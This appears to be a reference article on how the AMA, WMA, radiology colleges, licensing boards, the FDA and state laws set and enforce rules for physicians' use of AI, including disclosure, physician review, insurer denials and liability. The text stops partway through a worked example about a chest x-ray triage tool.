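# Medical associations' and radiology colleges' principles for AI in clinical practice, and how they are enforced

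## Who sets professional rules for medical AI and what force the rules have

Physicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarize research, draft clinical notes, translate for patients and help interpret medical images. Medical associations, radiology colleges and licensing bodies have issued rules for this use, including who is responsible for an AI tool's mistakes, what to tell patients about the tool, and how to keep it from serving some groups worse than others. Many of these bodies prefer the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports rather than replaces human judgment.

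The force of a rule depends mostly on who wrote it and what that body can do to a physician who breaks it. The consequences range from a colleague's disapproval to the end of a career.

| Kind of body | Examples | What it can do to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary association | American Medical Association (AMA), World Medical Association (WMA) | Publish ethical standards; the AMA can also censure, suspend or expel a member |
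| Specialty college | American College of Radiology, Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists | Set standards for the specialty and discipline its own members |
| Licensing board | State medical boards in the US | Restrict, suspend or revoke the license to practice |
| Governments and courts | Legislatures, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judges | Make binding law, control which products reach the market, award damages |

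The WMA has the least direct relationship with individual physicians. Its members are national medical associations, which it calls Constituent Members, and it has to work through them. In its guidance on strikes, for example, it asks each national association to ensure that physicians know and meet their ethical obligations. The WMA itself cannot punish physicians who fail to meet them.

The Australian and New Zealand college has more leverage over radiologists than the American College of Radiology because it runs the training and examinations through which doctors in those two countries become radiologists. The American college is a membership society, and radiologists who leave it keep their certificates, which come from a separate body, the American Board of Radiology. Neither college issues licenses. Specialty societies do have at least one recognized disciplinary role that bears on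 AI. AMA (2022) holds them responsible, together with licensing boards, for sanctioning physicians who give false or misleading expert testimony. Courts depend on expert testimony to learn what a competent physician would have done, with or without software.

### AMA policy and the AMA Code

The American Medical Association (AMA) gives every position a letter and a number, and the letter shows where the position came from. H and D policies come from the House of Delegates, the assembly that votes on reports and resolutions at the association's meetings. H policies record the association's view on a health issue, while D policies instruct the board of trustees to act, for example by drafting model legislation or studying a problem. The association then pursues these positions by lobbying Congress and state legislatures, litigating, pressing regulators, and working through its representatives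 on standard-setting and accreditation bodies.

The AMA adopted its first AI policy, H-480.940, "Augmented Intelligence in Health Care", in June 2018. The policy, reprinted beneath a resolution for the 2026 annual meeting (AMA, 2026), opens with the opportunity before "our American Medical Association". It sets out a program for the association to pursue, not rules for physicians treating patients. The AMA's House of Delegates added more AI policies in June 2026, whose demands fall mostly on people outside the AMA. According to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte described them as demanding transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage decisions.

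The AMA Code of Medical Ethics, labeled with the letter E, addresses physicians' own conduct. It consists of a short set of principles and the opinions in which the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs applies them to more than 200 issues. The council can issue opinions on its own authority, but it usually submits a report to the House of Delegates first. According to the AMA, the report's recommendations become opinions once the House adopts them. For example, the House adopted recommendations on palliative care at its 2024 interim meeting, and the council filed the finished opinion in 2025.

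The AMA's *Preface & Preamble* to the Code describes the opinions as guidance and "not laws or rules", but their verbs indicate different levels of obligation. "Must" means that ethics requires an action and the physician has no discretion. "Should" marks what the AMA expects in most cases but not necessarily all, and "may" marks what is permissible under stated conditions. To judge how seriously the AMA means a sentence about AI, a reader can start with the letter in front of the policy number and, for an opinion in the Code, the verb.

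The Code still applies to care that involves AI, because Opinion 1.1.6 gives physicians a shared obligation to ensure that care is safe, effective and equitable. But this general duty leaves most of the practical questions open, such as how closely a radiologist has to check an AI finding before signing a report.

The AMA's *Opinion of the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs* (2025) acknowledges that the Code remains focused on physicians, even though organizations now shape, and sometimes dictate, what physicians do. By 2022, 74% of practicing physicians were employees, and 52.1% worked for hospitals or health systems. In June 2025 the House backed the Code's "continued evolution" toward guidance on how organizations and physicians can meet their obligations together. This gap matters a lot for AI because the deployer (the hospital, practice or insurer that puts a tool into use) often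 chooses the tool instead of the physician. Adding rules for hospitals to the Code would still give the AMA little power over them, since the penalties it can impose all concern a physician's membership.

### What the AMA can do to a member

Under the AMA's *CEJA rules in cases of original jurisdiction*, a complaint of more than local concern goes first to an investigating jury. If the jury finds probable cause, it submits a statement of charges to the association's president, who passes it to the Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs (CEJA). The physician has 30 days to answer, and the council treats unanswered charges as admitted. One or more council members hold a hearing, at which the AMA's general counsel prosecutes and the technical rules of evidence do not apply. The parties then have 21 days to object to the hearing officer's report before the full council decides. The council can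 acquit, admonish or censure the physician, place them on probation, or suspend or expel them.

Expulsion from the American Medical Association (AMA) is a modest penalty, because physicians do not need to be members to practice. The AMA's Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs has no jurisdiction over physicians who never joined. The council also hears members' appeals against ethics decisions by state and specialty societies, according to the AMA's *Judicial function of the Council on Ethical & Judicial Affairs (CEJA)*.

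The council seldom uncovers misconduct itself. It learns of most cases because a state board has already acted against a member's license, and it works from the board's factual record. If a physician misuses an AI tool, the AMA will therefore probably be among the last to act. The council can report its own action to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals consult when they hire, and it routinely does so in the most severe cases. These reports add somewhat to the effect of the board's action.

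### How boards and courts borrow the Code

The Code has more force when licensing boards apply it, because they can suspend or revoke a license. Some boards use the Code to decide what counts as unethical. The Maine Board of Licensure in Medicine's *Medical Ethics* (2001) names the Code as "one of the primary sources" for defining ethical behavior by physicians and physician assistants, and records that the board had relied on it for at least 14 years. American Medical News (2004) reported that Regina Benjamin, who spent 13 years on Alabama's board, told a panel that the board used the Code extensively.

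Tennessee's Board of Medical Examiners has adopted the Code, so breaching its ethical guidance can put a doctor's license at risk. The Code includes an opinion on treating oneself and one's family. Tennessee Medical Association's *What you need to know about the Medical Licensing boards* describes three members who contacted the association's lawyers in a single month about investigations or formal charges over prescribing for themselves or their families. The usual violation was a technical one, failing to keep medical records on family members.

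Maine's board adopted the Code with its current opinions, but not House policy. Its adoption of the Code therefore does not bind Maine physicians to a statement about AI in H-480.940, however firmly worded. The statement would bind them if the council also wrote it into an opinion or the board adopted it in a rule of its own.

Courts draw on the AMA Code more selectively. *AMA Code Says* (2001), an article in the association's ethics journal, lists Cruzan, Tarasoff and Roe v. Wade among the landmark decisions that cited the Code. In Bouvia v. Superior Court, a physically disabled but mentally competent woman asked for her forced feeding through a nasal tube to stop. The California court quoted an AMA opinion in holding that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if the refusal hastens death.

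A citation in support of a patient's right does not make the Code enforceable, and courts have generally refused to treat a breach of professional ethics as malpractice in itself. In an Arizona case, a patient sued a radiologist who had not reported abnormalities on an x-ray directly to the patient. An appellate court relied partly on an AMA ethics opinion to find a duty to report. The state's supreme court declined to derive a duty from the profession's ethics, though it accepted that ethical rules can help establish the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician would have done. AMA statements on AI will most likely be used in lawsuits the same way, as evidence that an expert witness can cite and the other side can dispute.

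### The term "augmented intelligence"

The AMA chose the term "augmented intelligence" in the board report that preceded its 2018 policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* quotes the report, which defines artificial intelligence as computational methods that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. The AMA considered "augmented" more appropriate for health care because it reflects what clinicians can do when they combine such methods with their own judgment. The term also conveys a norm that health care AI should assist professional judgment and never override it. Other bodies have adopted the term. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians, the internists' association, used it in 2024 and again in its 2026 position paper.

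One objection to the term "augmented intelligence" is that it reflects a hope about how people will use the software more than what the software does. The same program augments a physician who checks its output and in effect replaces one who signs whatever it produces. WMA (2025) uses the term but concedes in the same sentence that AI "may perform independently" in specific, well-defined tasks, though always under human accountability. A system that performs independently isn't augmenting anyone's judgment in that task, so the principle then only determines who is accountable.

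Critics of the Code had long complained, American Medical News noted in 2004, that doctors wrote it for doctors and used it to protect themselves. A name for the technology that implies a continued role for physicians is open to the same complaint. The objection seems fair, but whether physician review makes patients safer is a question for experiments.

### Which AI tools the FDA regulates

Professional rules matter most where no government agency has checked the product. In the United States, whether an agency checks software depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient) from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption,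 but unlike the statute, this guidance is not legally binding.

Software escapes only if it passes four tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information of the kind found in patient records, clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
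4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA considers a program a device if it analyzes brain images to distinguish a stroke caused by a blocked vessel from one caused by bleeding, but not if it warns a physician about a drug interaction using current labeling and shows its source. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses a radiologist's own written findings to draft a summary with a suggested diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. The requirements do apply if the same software analyzes the image to generate the findings itself.

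The fourth test makes the legal exemption depend on whether physicians can review the software's reasoning for themselves. The FDA's concern is automation bias, which it defines as people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion and expects to worsen under time pressure. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device even when it uses only the patient's record, because the clinician has no time to examine the reasoning behind it. Less urgent software can be exempt only if the developer has made review possible. The test does not cover whether busy physicians actually carry out the review, which is left to them and their employers.

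The FDA has signaled that some functions that help with clinical documentation are administrative support and so need not pass the four tests. But it remains unclear how the agency views the full range of note-writing software, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

### How many physicians use AI

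Much of physicians' AI use is for documentation. The fullest recent figures come from AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 US physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), describes the survey's headline figure of 81%, up from 38% in 2023, as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices.

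The survey report describes the 81% more carefully, as "any awareness or use". Physicians were given a list of 17 uses and chose those they currently incorporate into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% chose at least one, and another 9% were unsure which AI uses their practice offered. The 81% includes both groups. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so its 38% is best compared with the 72%, which is still close to a doubling in three years. The exact size of the rise is uncertain because the list of uses grew from 15 to 17, the 2026 results include partly completed questionnaires, and all the answers are self-reported by volunteers.

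The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Another 30% used AI to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% each used it to document visits and billing codes and to summarize charts. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. Much everyday use is therefore probably of a kind that the FDA does not review, which leaves professional bodies, employers and physicians to judge whether the tools are good enough.

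The survey's other widely quoted figure, that 88% of physicians worry about losing skills to AI, combines those who were "very, somewhat, or mildly concerned". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 70% for the skills of medical students and residents, 40% for colleagues' skills, and 28% for their own. Physicians with less than ten years in practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with more than thirty (21%).

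The AMA also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks came first, with 31% of respondents ranking them at the top. New requirements to obtain patients' consent to AI, or to disclose its use to them, came last, though patients might well rank the seven actions differently.

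## The American Medical Association's principles of November 2024

The AMA's fullest statement on AI is a nine-part policy that its House of Delegates adopted on November 12, 2024. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* contains the text and the board of trustees' reasons for it. The policy's demands range from how developers describe their training data to how insurers deny claims.

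### From the 2018 policy to the 2024 vote

When the AMA wrote H-480.940 in 2018, physicians mostly had medical devices and clinical decision support in mind. The policy committed the association to promoting well-designed, clinically validated AI, teaching physicians and patients about its limits, and exploring legal questions such as intellectual property. H-480.939, which followed in 2019, was more specific about regulation. The House wanted oversight to depend on a tool's risks and benefits, taking into account its intended use, the evidence that it is safe and fair, how far it automates a task, and the conditions in which people use it.

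Both policies soon looked dated. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let physicians use generative AI (software that creates text, images or other content) without a hospital having to buy it. Insurers, meanwhile, were using algorithms to process claims. In another policy, D-480.956, delegates called for closer regulation of AI in prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. They wanted reviewers to have no incentive to deny care, and a person to examine the patient's records before any denial.

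In November 2023 the AMA's board approved lobbying principles, drafted by the AMA's Council on Legislation, on oversight, disclosure, liability, privacy and insurers. In June 2024 the board brought a report based on them to the House of Delegates, but delegates objected to the recommendations on disclosure, and that version did not become policy. The board returned in November 2024 with a revised report that defended disclosure at length, and the House adopted its recommendations.

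### What the AMA asks of physicians and their employers

The AMA's central demand is a physician-in-the-loop, meaning that a licensed physician reviews AI output before it affects care and keeps final authority. The House allowed "few exceptions" and named none. It also wanted physicians to apply their judgment earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm increases, presumably to catch a dangerous recommendation before other decisions depend on it.

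The person in the loop has to be a physician with the training to provide the same service without AI. This definition excludes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which fits the AMA's long campaign against letting them practice without physician supervision. Taken literally, it also excludes many physicians. Family doctors buy software to screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease because they usually cannot read the photographs themselves. If an eye specialist had to review every result, much of the benefit would disappear. The definition makes more sense for a radiologist reading scans with AI, who at least has the knowledge to notice a mistake.

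When AI affects access to care or a medical decision at the point of care, the AMA wants deployers to disclose and document its use "to both physicians and/or patients". A hospital that told only its physicians could argue that it had complied. The next clause is firmer, stating that the medical record should show any use of AI that directly affects care, access to care, medical decisions or the record itself. Patients who looked at their records could find it there. In June 2025 the AMA's House of Delegates returned to disclosure and again concentrated on professionals, recognizing a need to tell physicians and other health professionals whenever AI plays a part in clinical care (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*).

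The policy has an unusually strict rule on AI-written text, under which no AI system may create records or messages on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. The rule covers AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. It would also stop an employer from turning on automatic replies to patients' messages without asking the physicians whose names appear on the replies. In June 2026 the House added a much weaker provision on training, out of concern that errors in AI-written notes could interfere with later care. Training before the use of AI in the record is "highly recommended" and should cover both the benefits and the potential harms of AI-generated documents, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026).

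Hospitals and practices have duties of their own under the 2024 policy. They should:

- adopt written policies before anyone uses generative AI, covering false answers, outdated training data, the lack of outside oversight, bias, privacy, cybersecurity and physicians' liability
- avoid AI whose risks they cannot mitigate, and AI that adds to clinicians' workload
- tell patients at the start of any interaction that they are dealing directly with AI, and label AI-written material meant for patients
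- monitor tools for unusual output.

The House left the clinical detail to medical specialty societies, which it considered best placed to identify appropriate uses and set standards in their own fields.

### What developers should disclose

The longest list in the policy concerns what a developer should tell a physician or other buyer before the sale:

- whether regulators have approved the tool
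- the technical standards and clinical guidelines behind it
- the problem it addresses, its intended use, and detailed instructions
- the patients and practice settings it is for
- its limitations and risks, including worse results for some groups
- how the developer involved the people the tool will affect
- the source, size, completeness, dates and diversity of the training data, and how accurately people labeled them
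- evidence of validation, including testing by clinical experts in the intended population, safeguards against fabricated output, results at similar practices, and checks for drift (a change in accuracy over time)
- its policy on data privacy and security, including any special protection for vulnerable groups
- how it maintains the algorithm, and whether it keeps training on patients' data
- who designed the tool, their conflicts of interest, and where physicians took part.

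The AMA wants scrutiny to rise with the risk to patients, but it set no tiers or thresholds. Its board expected the most transparency about medical devices, clinical decision support and chatbots that talk to patients, and less about tools for administration and practice management. If a developer withholds something on the list, physicians "should carefully consider whether or not to engage" with the product, and should take more care as the danger from a wrong answer grows. A large hospital system can use this advice as leverage in a negotiation, but a small practice can probably only choose whether to buy.

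Some developers cannot supply the whole list. Many medical products now run on general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which do not publish full details of their training data. The firm selling the product can describe the data it used to adapt and test the model, but not the data used to train the underlying model. For these products, evidence of validation is much more useful to a buyer than the developer's account of the training data.

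Developers should let individuals opt out of generative AI tools or request deletion of their data. The House extended this right to training data, which is a demanding standard because removing one person's information from a trained model is technically difficult. Developers should also protect their systems against malicious input, use what physicians type mainly to improve the product, and give users a way to report false medical information.

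The 2024 list does not include an explanation of how a tool reached a particular answer. According to Robeznieks, delegates addressed this in June 2025 by making explainable AI the expected form for clinical use and saying that exceptions should be rare. An explanation counts only if a qualified person can interpret it and act on it. Independent parties such as regulators or specialty societies must judge whether a product is explainable, and developers may not certify their own. Concerns about intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

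One can reasonably argue against making explainability the norm. Physicians have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials showed that they worked. Explanations can also mislead. A language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any diagnosis, whether or not the rationale describes how it reached the answer, and a physician who finds it convincing may check the answer less carefully. The delegates seem to have anticipated part of this problem, since they warned against accepting an explanation in place of other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomized trials, and required safety and efficacy data even for tools that qualify as exceptions.

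In June 2026 the House considered the medical evidence behind AI recommendations. A physician who consults a clinical guideline can usually see whether a recommendation rests on large trials or on expert opinion, but an AI tool may mix the two in one confidently worded paragraph. Henry reports that the AMA will therefore work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and evaluating evidence in clinical decision support. Developers have nothing to comply with until those standards are finished. The AMA's science council also told delegates that the long-term effect of AI on patients' outcomes was still unknown.

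### Disclosure and informed consent

The delegates who objected in June 2024 worried that hospitals would have to disclose every algorithm they ran, including those in electronic health records and administrative systems. They also thought the recommendations came close to requiring informed consent for AI and feared that telling patients about its use would damage the patient-physician relationship.

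The AMA board addressed the first concern by defining disclosure narrowly, as telling physicians or patients about AI that directly affects medical decisions and treatment recommendations at the point of care. The definition excludes software that assigns appointment times.

The board argued that disclosure, which gives patients information, should not be confused with informed consent, which asks for their permission. It thought disclosure could build trust and accountability without the paperwork, complex legal language and delays in care that informed consent can bring. It cited support for disclosure from the American College of Radiology and the American College of Physicians. It also relied on the AMA Code of Medical Ethics, which already requires physicians to tell patients about tools that influence treatment recommendations. Another reason was that the board expected transparency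 to help protect physicians from liability by making it easier to trace an error to the software.

The board is right as a matter of definition. Physicians do not ask permission to consult a textbook or a risk calculator, and a patient consents to an operation, not to how the surgeon decided to recommend it. A right to refuse AI would also be hard to honor in a hospital that has built AI into its scanners or record system.

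But the board's reasons are mostly about consent forms, which are the least important part of informed consent. The important part is the conversation in which a patient learns what a reasonable person would want to know before agreeing to treatment. The passage of the Code that the board relied on also concerns the information patients need for "informed, well-considered decisions". If the use of AI is important enough to a patient's decision that a physician has to mention it, it's hard to see why it would not belong in the consent conversation.

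Under the policy, patients can ask for an additional review by a licensed clinician, which falls short of a right to refuse AI. However, the board wrote that disclosure concerns "the 'when' and not the 'what'". A patient who is told only that AI contributed to a diagnosis, and not how the tool might be wrong, has little basis for deciding whether to ask for a review.

The distinction seems sound where the physician can check the AI's output and would still support the recommendation without it. It is much weaker where the physician relies on output he or she cannot check, because the tool's error rate is then one of the risks of the treatment, and patients are entitled to hear about risks before they agree.

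### Example: a small practice and a diagnostic tool

The FDA may never have reviewed a generative AI tool that reads family physicians' typed notes and suggests diagnoses, since software of this kind can be exempt from device regulation.

Before buying, the physicians should ask the vendor for everything on the AMA's disclosure list, especially results from practices like theirs. They need a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the vendor under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA. A "HIPAA compliant" label is not enough, because the AMA board warned that some companies had used it to mislead customers. The practice also needs staff training and its own written policy on generative AI. The AMA has an eight-step guide to setting up this kind of governance, written for health care organizations in general.

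The hardest step is local validation, which means testing the tool on the practice's own patients before relying on it. The board urged physicians to choose carefully, using tools with validated performance in their practice setting. The three physicians could run the tool on 300 old charts and compare its suggestions with the final diagnoses. But if one visit in a hundred involves a dangerous illness, the charts will contain only about three. A tool that misses 40% of dangerous illnesses would still catch all three about a fifth of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). The practice can't establish by itself that the tool is safe, so it has to trust the developer's evidence. Taken strictly, the AMA's advice to avoid AI whose risks an organization cannot mitigate would keep many small practices from using such tools.

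Suppose they buy the tool anyway, and a 62-year-old patient arrives with weeks of back pain and fatigue. A blood test shows mild anemia, and the tool suggests muscle strain and iron deficiency. The physician is qualified under the AMA's definition, because family physicians routinely assess these complaints without AI. The physician should weigh the suggestions independently and record the use of AI in the chart. If the policy is read with due weight given to the Code, the physician should also tell the patient about the use of AI. Another clinician should review the case if the patient asks. If the tool also drafts the note, the physician has to read and approve it.

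Months later the patient is diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that can cause this combination of symptoms. The AMA's principles help the practice less here than they did when it bought the tool. The chart shows that the physician used AI, but it may not show what the tool suggested, since the policy does not expressly require anyone to keep the output. The practice and the developer should both be monitoring the tool for unusual results, though a single missed cancer may not look unusual. The policy does not require the practice to report the error to a regulator or warn other users. The House did oppose "gag clauses", contract terms that stop customers from discussing a product's flaws, and wanted no one to pay for tools sold under them. The physician's duty to tell the patient about the error comes from the Code. The AMA believes physicians should not be liable for flaws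 they had no reason to know about.

### Insurers and physician review

The AMA was much more specific about insurers than about its own members. It said that if an automated system recommends limiting or denying care, the insurer should send the case to a physician licensed in the patient's state who practices the specialty that normally treats the condition. The treating physician should be able to discuss the case with the reviewer before the insurer decides. Insurers should also audit their systems regularly and publish approval, denial and appeal rates with demographic data.

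Physicians have a financial interest in fewer denials, but the AMA board could also cite troubling reports. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, had reported that the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each. In two class actions filed in 2023, patients accused UnitedHealthcare and Humana of using an AI model called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly and disabled people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The plaintiffs alleged that 90% of the model's denials were faulty. That figure may not represent all denials, because it comes from those that patients appealed, and few patients appeal.

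The AMA's demand that insurers not base decisions on algorithms developed from "similar" patients goes too far if taken literally, because nearly every predictive model is built on data from other patients, and physicians also learn from other patients. A more workable rule would let insurers use such a prediction but not decide a case on it alone.

California took roughly this approach in SB 1120, a bill sponsored by the California Medical Association. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, after the AMA's call for human review in D-480.956 but before the November principles. Since January 1, 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still use AI in their reviews, but they must consider the patient's history and circumstances and cannot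 rely solely on group data. The AMA's version is stricter because it requires a physician from the same specialty.

California's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the statute. They can inspect insurers' tools, and a health plan that willfully breaks the law commits a crime. It is unclear whether either department has yet penalized an insurer under the AI provisions. Violations would be hard to detect from outside. Cigna's physicians signed the denials that ProPublica described, so requiring a physician to make the decision would not have prevented those denials unless regulators also looked at how much time and information the physicians had.

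Texas has a similar law, SB 815. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, only a qualified human reviewer may determine that care is medically unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and the state's insurance department may audit insurers' algorithms. Neither state can do much about the plans in the UnitedHealthcare and Humana lawsuits, because federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage. State insurance law also mostly doesn't apply to self-funded plans, through which many large employers insure their workers.

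This is probably why the AMA has kept pressing for federal rules as well as state ones. The AMA announced that in June 2026 its House of Delegates opposed letting autonomous or semiautonomous AI substitute for physician review in coverage decisions. Henry reports that delegates also want insurers that deny care to give the patient and physician the tool's clinical logic, evidence and version history. The version history could help in an appeal, since the insurer may have updated its software between the denial and the second review. Delegates also called for an audit of each tool at least once a year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially.

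### Federal oversight of generative AI

The 2024 policy called for national rules on health care AI and stated that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient". The board was referring to the federal government's reliance on public promises by large AI companies. The same criticism applies to the AMA's own principles, because developers and hospitals are free to ignore them.

The AMA later made more specific requests in 2026 letters to Congress, Medical Economics reports. It asked for chatbots to disclose that they are machines and whether a clinician is overseeing the conversation. It also asked Congress to prohibit them from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, with FDA review for any tool that does so. The AMA argued that existing rules, written for static products, cannot handle software that moves from casual conversation to something like therapy within one session, and that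 a disclaimer should not exempt a chatbot from review.

The FDA is considering the same problem for medical devices. On August 18, 2026, it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten (2026) explains that the agency would base its expectations on the clinical significance of what a device does and how autonomously it does it. Before approval, a device would undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modeled on physicians' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After approval, manufacturers might have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model it is built on. Such monitoring would address part of the gap in the AMA's disclosure list, which gives a buyer no way to learn that another company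 has changed the underlying model.

The AMA responded in October by proposing risk-based oversight that would protect patients while supporting "responsible medical device innovation". Agreement on the details looks distant. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory affairs professionals.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is convincing for testing before sale, which few hospitals and almost no small practices could do well, but less so once a tool is in use. The deployer has the patients' records and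 can see when the tool does badly on them, while the developer may hear about it only if someone complains.

New FDA device rules would probably not cover most of the software that physicians use every day, so even if the FDA did everything the AMA asked, much of the AMA's request for national governance would remain unmet.

### Which demands bind anyone

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted the 2024 principles as ordinary policy, not as opinions in the Code of Medical Ethics, and the AMA estimated that adopting them would cost less than $500. In 2026, the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs submitted a resolution that described parts of the text as "general guidance." Any legal or professional force behind the principles' demands comes from other sources.

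| The AMA's demand | What can compel it |
|---|---|
| Physicians tell patients about AI that influences treatment | The AMA Code's general duty of openness, where a licensing board has adopted the Code |
| Physicians review AI-written notes before signing | No AI-specific rule from the AMA, but physicians answer for records they sign |
| Practices protect patient data when using generative AI | HIPAA |
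| Hospitals adopt a policy before using generative AI | Nothing the AMA controls |
| Developers disclose training data and validation | FDA labeling rules in part, for medical devices; otherwise buyers' refusal to buy |
| A qualified person makes an insurer's decision to deny care | SB 1120 in California and SB 815 in Texas, for plans under state law |
| Insurers audit their tools yearly and publish denial rates | AMA lobbying, though Texas regulators may carry out audits of their own |
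| Government sets national rules for health care AI | AMA lobbying |

The AMA could strengthen physicians' duties more easily than anyone else's, because its ethics council can write opinions for the AMA Code of Medical Ethics without waiting for a legislature. When the House of Delegates adopted the principles, the AMA board acknowledged that the Code had no separate guidance on AI.

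## The World Medical Association's statement of October 2025

Representatives of 27 national medical associations founded the World Medical Association (WMA) in Paris in September 1947, a month after a tribunal in Nuremberg sentenced Nazi doctors. The trial led the new body to focus on ethics rather than simply defend physicians' interests. Its best-known texts are the Declaration of Geneva, a modern Hippocratic oath, and the Declaration of Helsinki on research with human subjects. In the preface to the World Medical Association's *Handbook of WMA Policies* (2025), its officers call the collection "ethical guidance, moral support and practical advice". By October 2026 the World Medical Association (2026) counted 117 member associations, representing more than 10 million physicians.

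In October 2025, delegates from 54 of those associations met in Porto, Portugal, and adopted 21 policies (World Medical Association, 2025), including the Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care. The statement shares much of its vocabulary with the AMA's 2024 principles, and Jack Resneck Jr. of the AMA chairs the WMA's Council. But the WMA was writing for both rich countries and countries with very few physicians, and some of its rules suit the latter badly.

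### What changed between Tbilisi and Porto

The Porto text replaced the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, adopted in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 2019. Most of the older text describes the technology. The recommendations in it concern what the WMA and its members should advocate, such as better training and a role for physicians in designing AI. The 2019 statement contains almost no rules for a physician using AI with a patient.

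| Subject | Tbilisi, 2019 | Porto, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that acts alone | Outside the text, which covered only systems that assist clinicians | Acceptable in specific, well-defined tasks, if a human is accountable |
| Physician review | A general principle that AI does not replace physicians | A licensed physician reviews every output before it affects care |
| Liability | Developers, and those who mandate a tool, are liable for its malfunctions and inaccurate output | Developers, physicians and health care organizations share liability in proportion to their roles |
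| Patients' consent | A call for new models of consent to the use of data | Information "where possible", "consent for governance", and a qualified right to refuse AI |
| Changes after installation | A warning that some systems keep learning | Continuous monitoring, including for drift |
| Data about clinicians | No provision | Limits on use, and a requirement of consent |

The change on liability was bad for physicians. In 2019 the World Medical Association reasoned that developers usually know most about a system's risks and are best placed to reduce them. It therefore wanted developers, and anyone who required physicians to use the system, to be liable when it malfunctioned. The Porto text adds physicians to the list of those who may be liable, without explaining why. A reasonable justification is that a physician who ignores a warning, or a hospital that never tests a tool on its own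 patients, can also cause the harm.

### The physician-in-the-loop rule

The WMA requires a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review and make the final decision on "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care". When a team treats the patient, the physician should consult the other licensed professionals but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

This rule is easier to meet than the AMA's in one respect, because the AMA requires the physician to have the training to provide the same service without AI. A family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs could review a retinal screening tool's output under the WMA's rule, though it's not obvious what the review would add. But the WMA's definition is stricter in that it has no exceptions, while the AMA allows a few.

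The requirement for a physician is hardest to meet in places that have few of them. Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of a human reader when health services screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis by chest x-ray. Many of the countries that need such screening have hardly any radiologists. A nurse or technician who acts on the software's result there breaks the Porto rule, even though the WMA also wants AI to close gaps in access and to suit low-resource settings. If no physician is available and a nurse may not review the result instead, people may not be screened at all.

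The World Medical Association used broader language in a joint statement to the World Health Assembly in May 2026 with the international bodies for nurses, dentists, pharmacists and physiotherapists. That statement referred to "licensed health professionals" and to the relationship between patients and health professionals. A declaration that the WHO and South Korea's health ministry presented in Seoul in October 2026 is looser still. According to the Korean journalist 조 (2026), in *보건분야 혁신에 AI 잠재력 확인…결정 과정과 감독은 인간이 담당해야*, it would limit AI to validated uses and to conditions in which human oversight is possible.

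### Applying the rule to a triage tool

Suppose a hospital network runs 4,000 chest x-rays a day through software that moves suspected emergencies, such as a collapsed lung, to the front of the radiologists' queue. A radiologist still reads every image eventually. By then the software's output, the order of the queue, has already affected care because patients at the back have waited longer.

To follow the rule as written, a physician would have to check each ranking before it took effect. At 30 seconds an image, this would take about 33 hours a day, or more than four shifts. A radiologist who has looked long enough to confirm the ranking has more or less read the image, so the tool would save no time.

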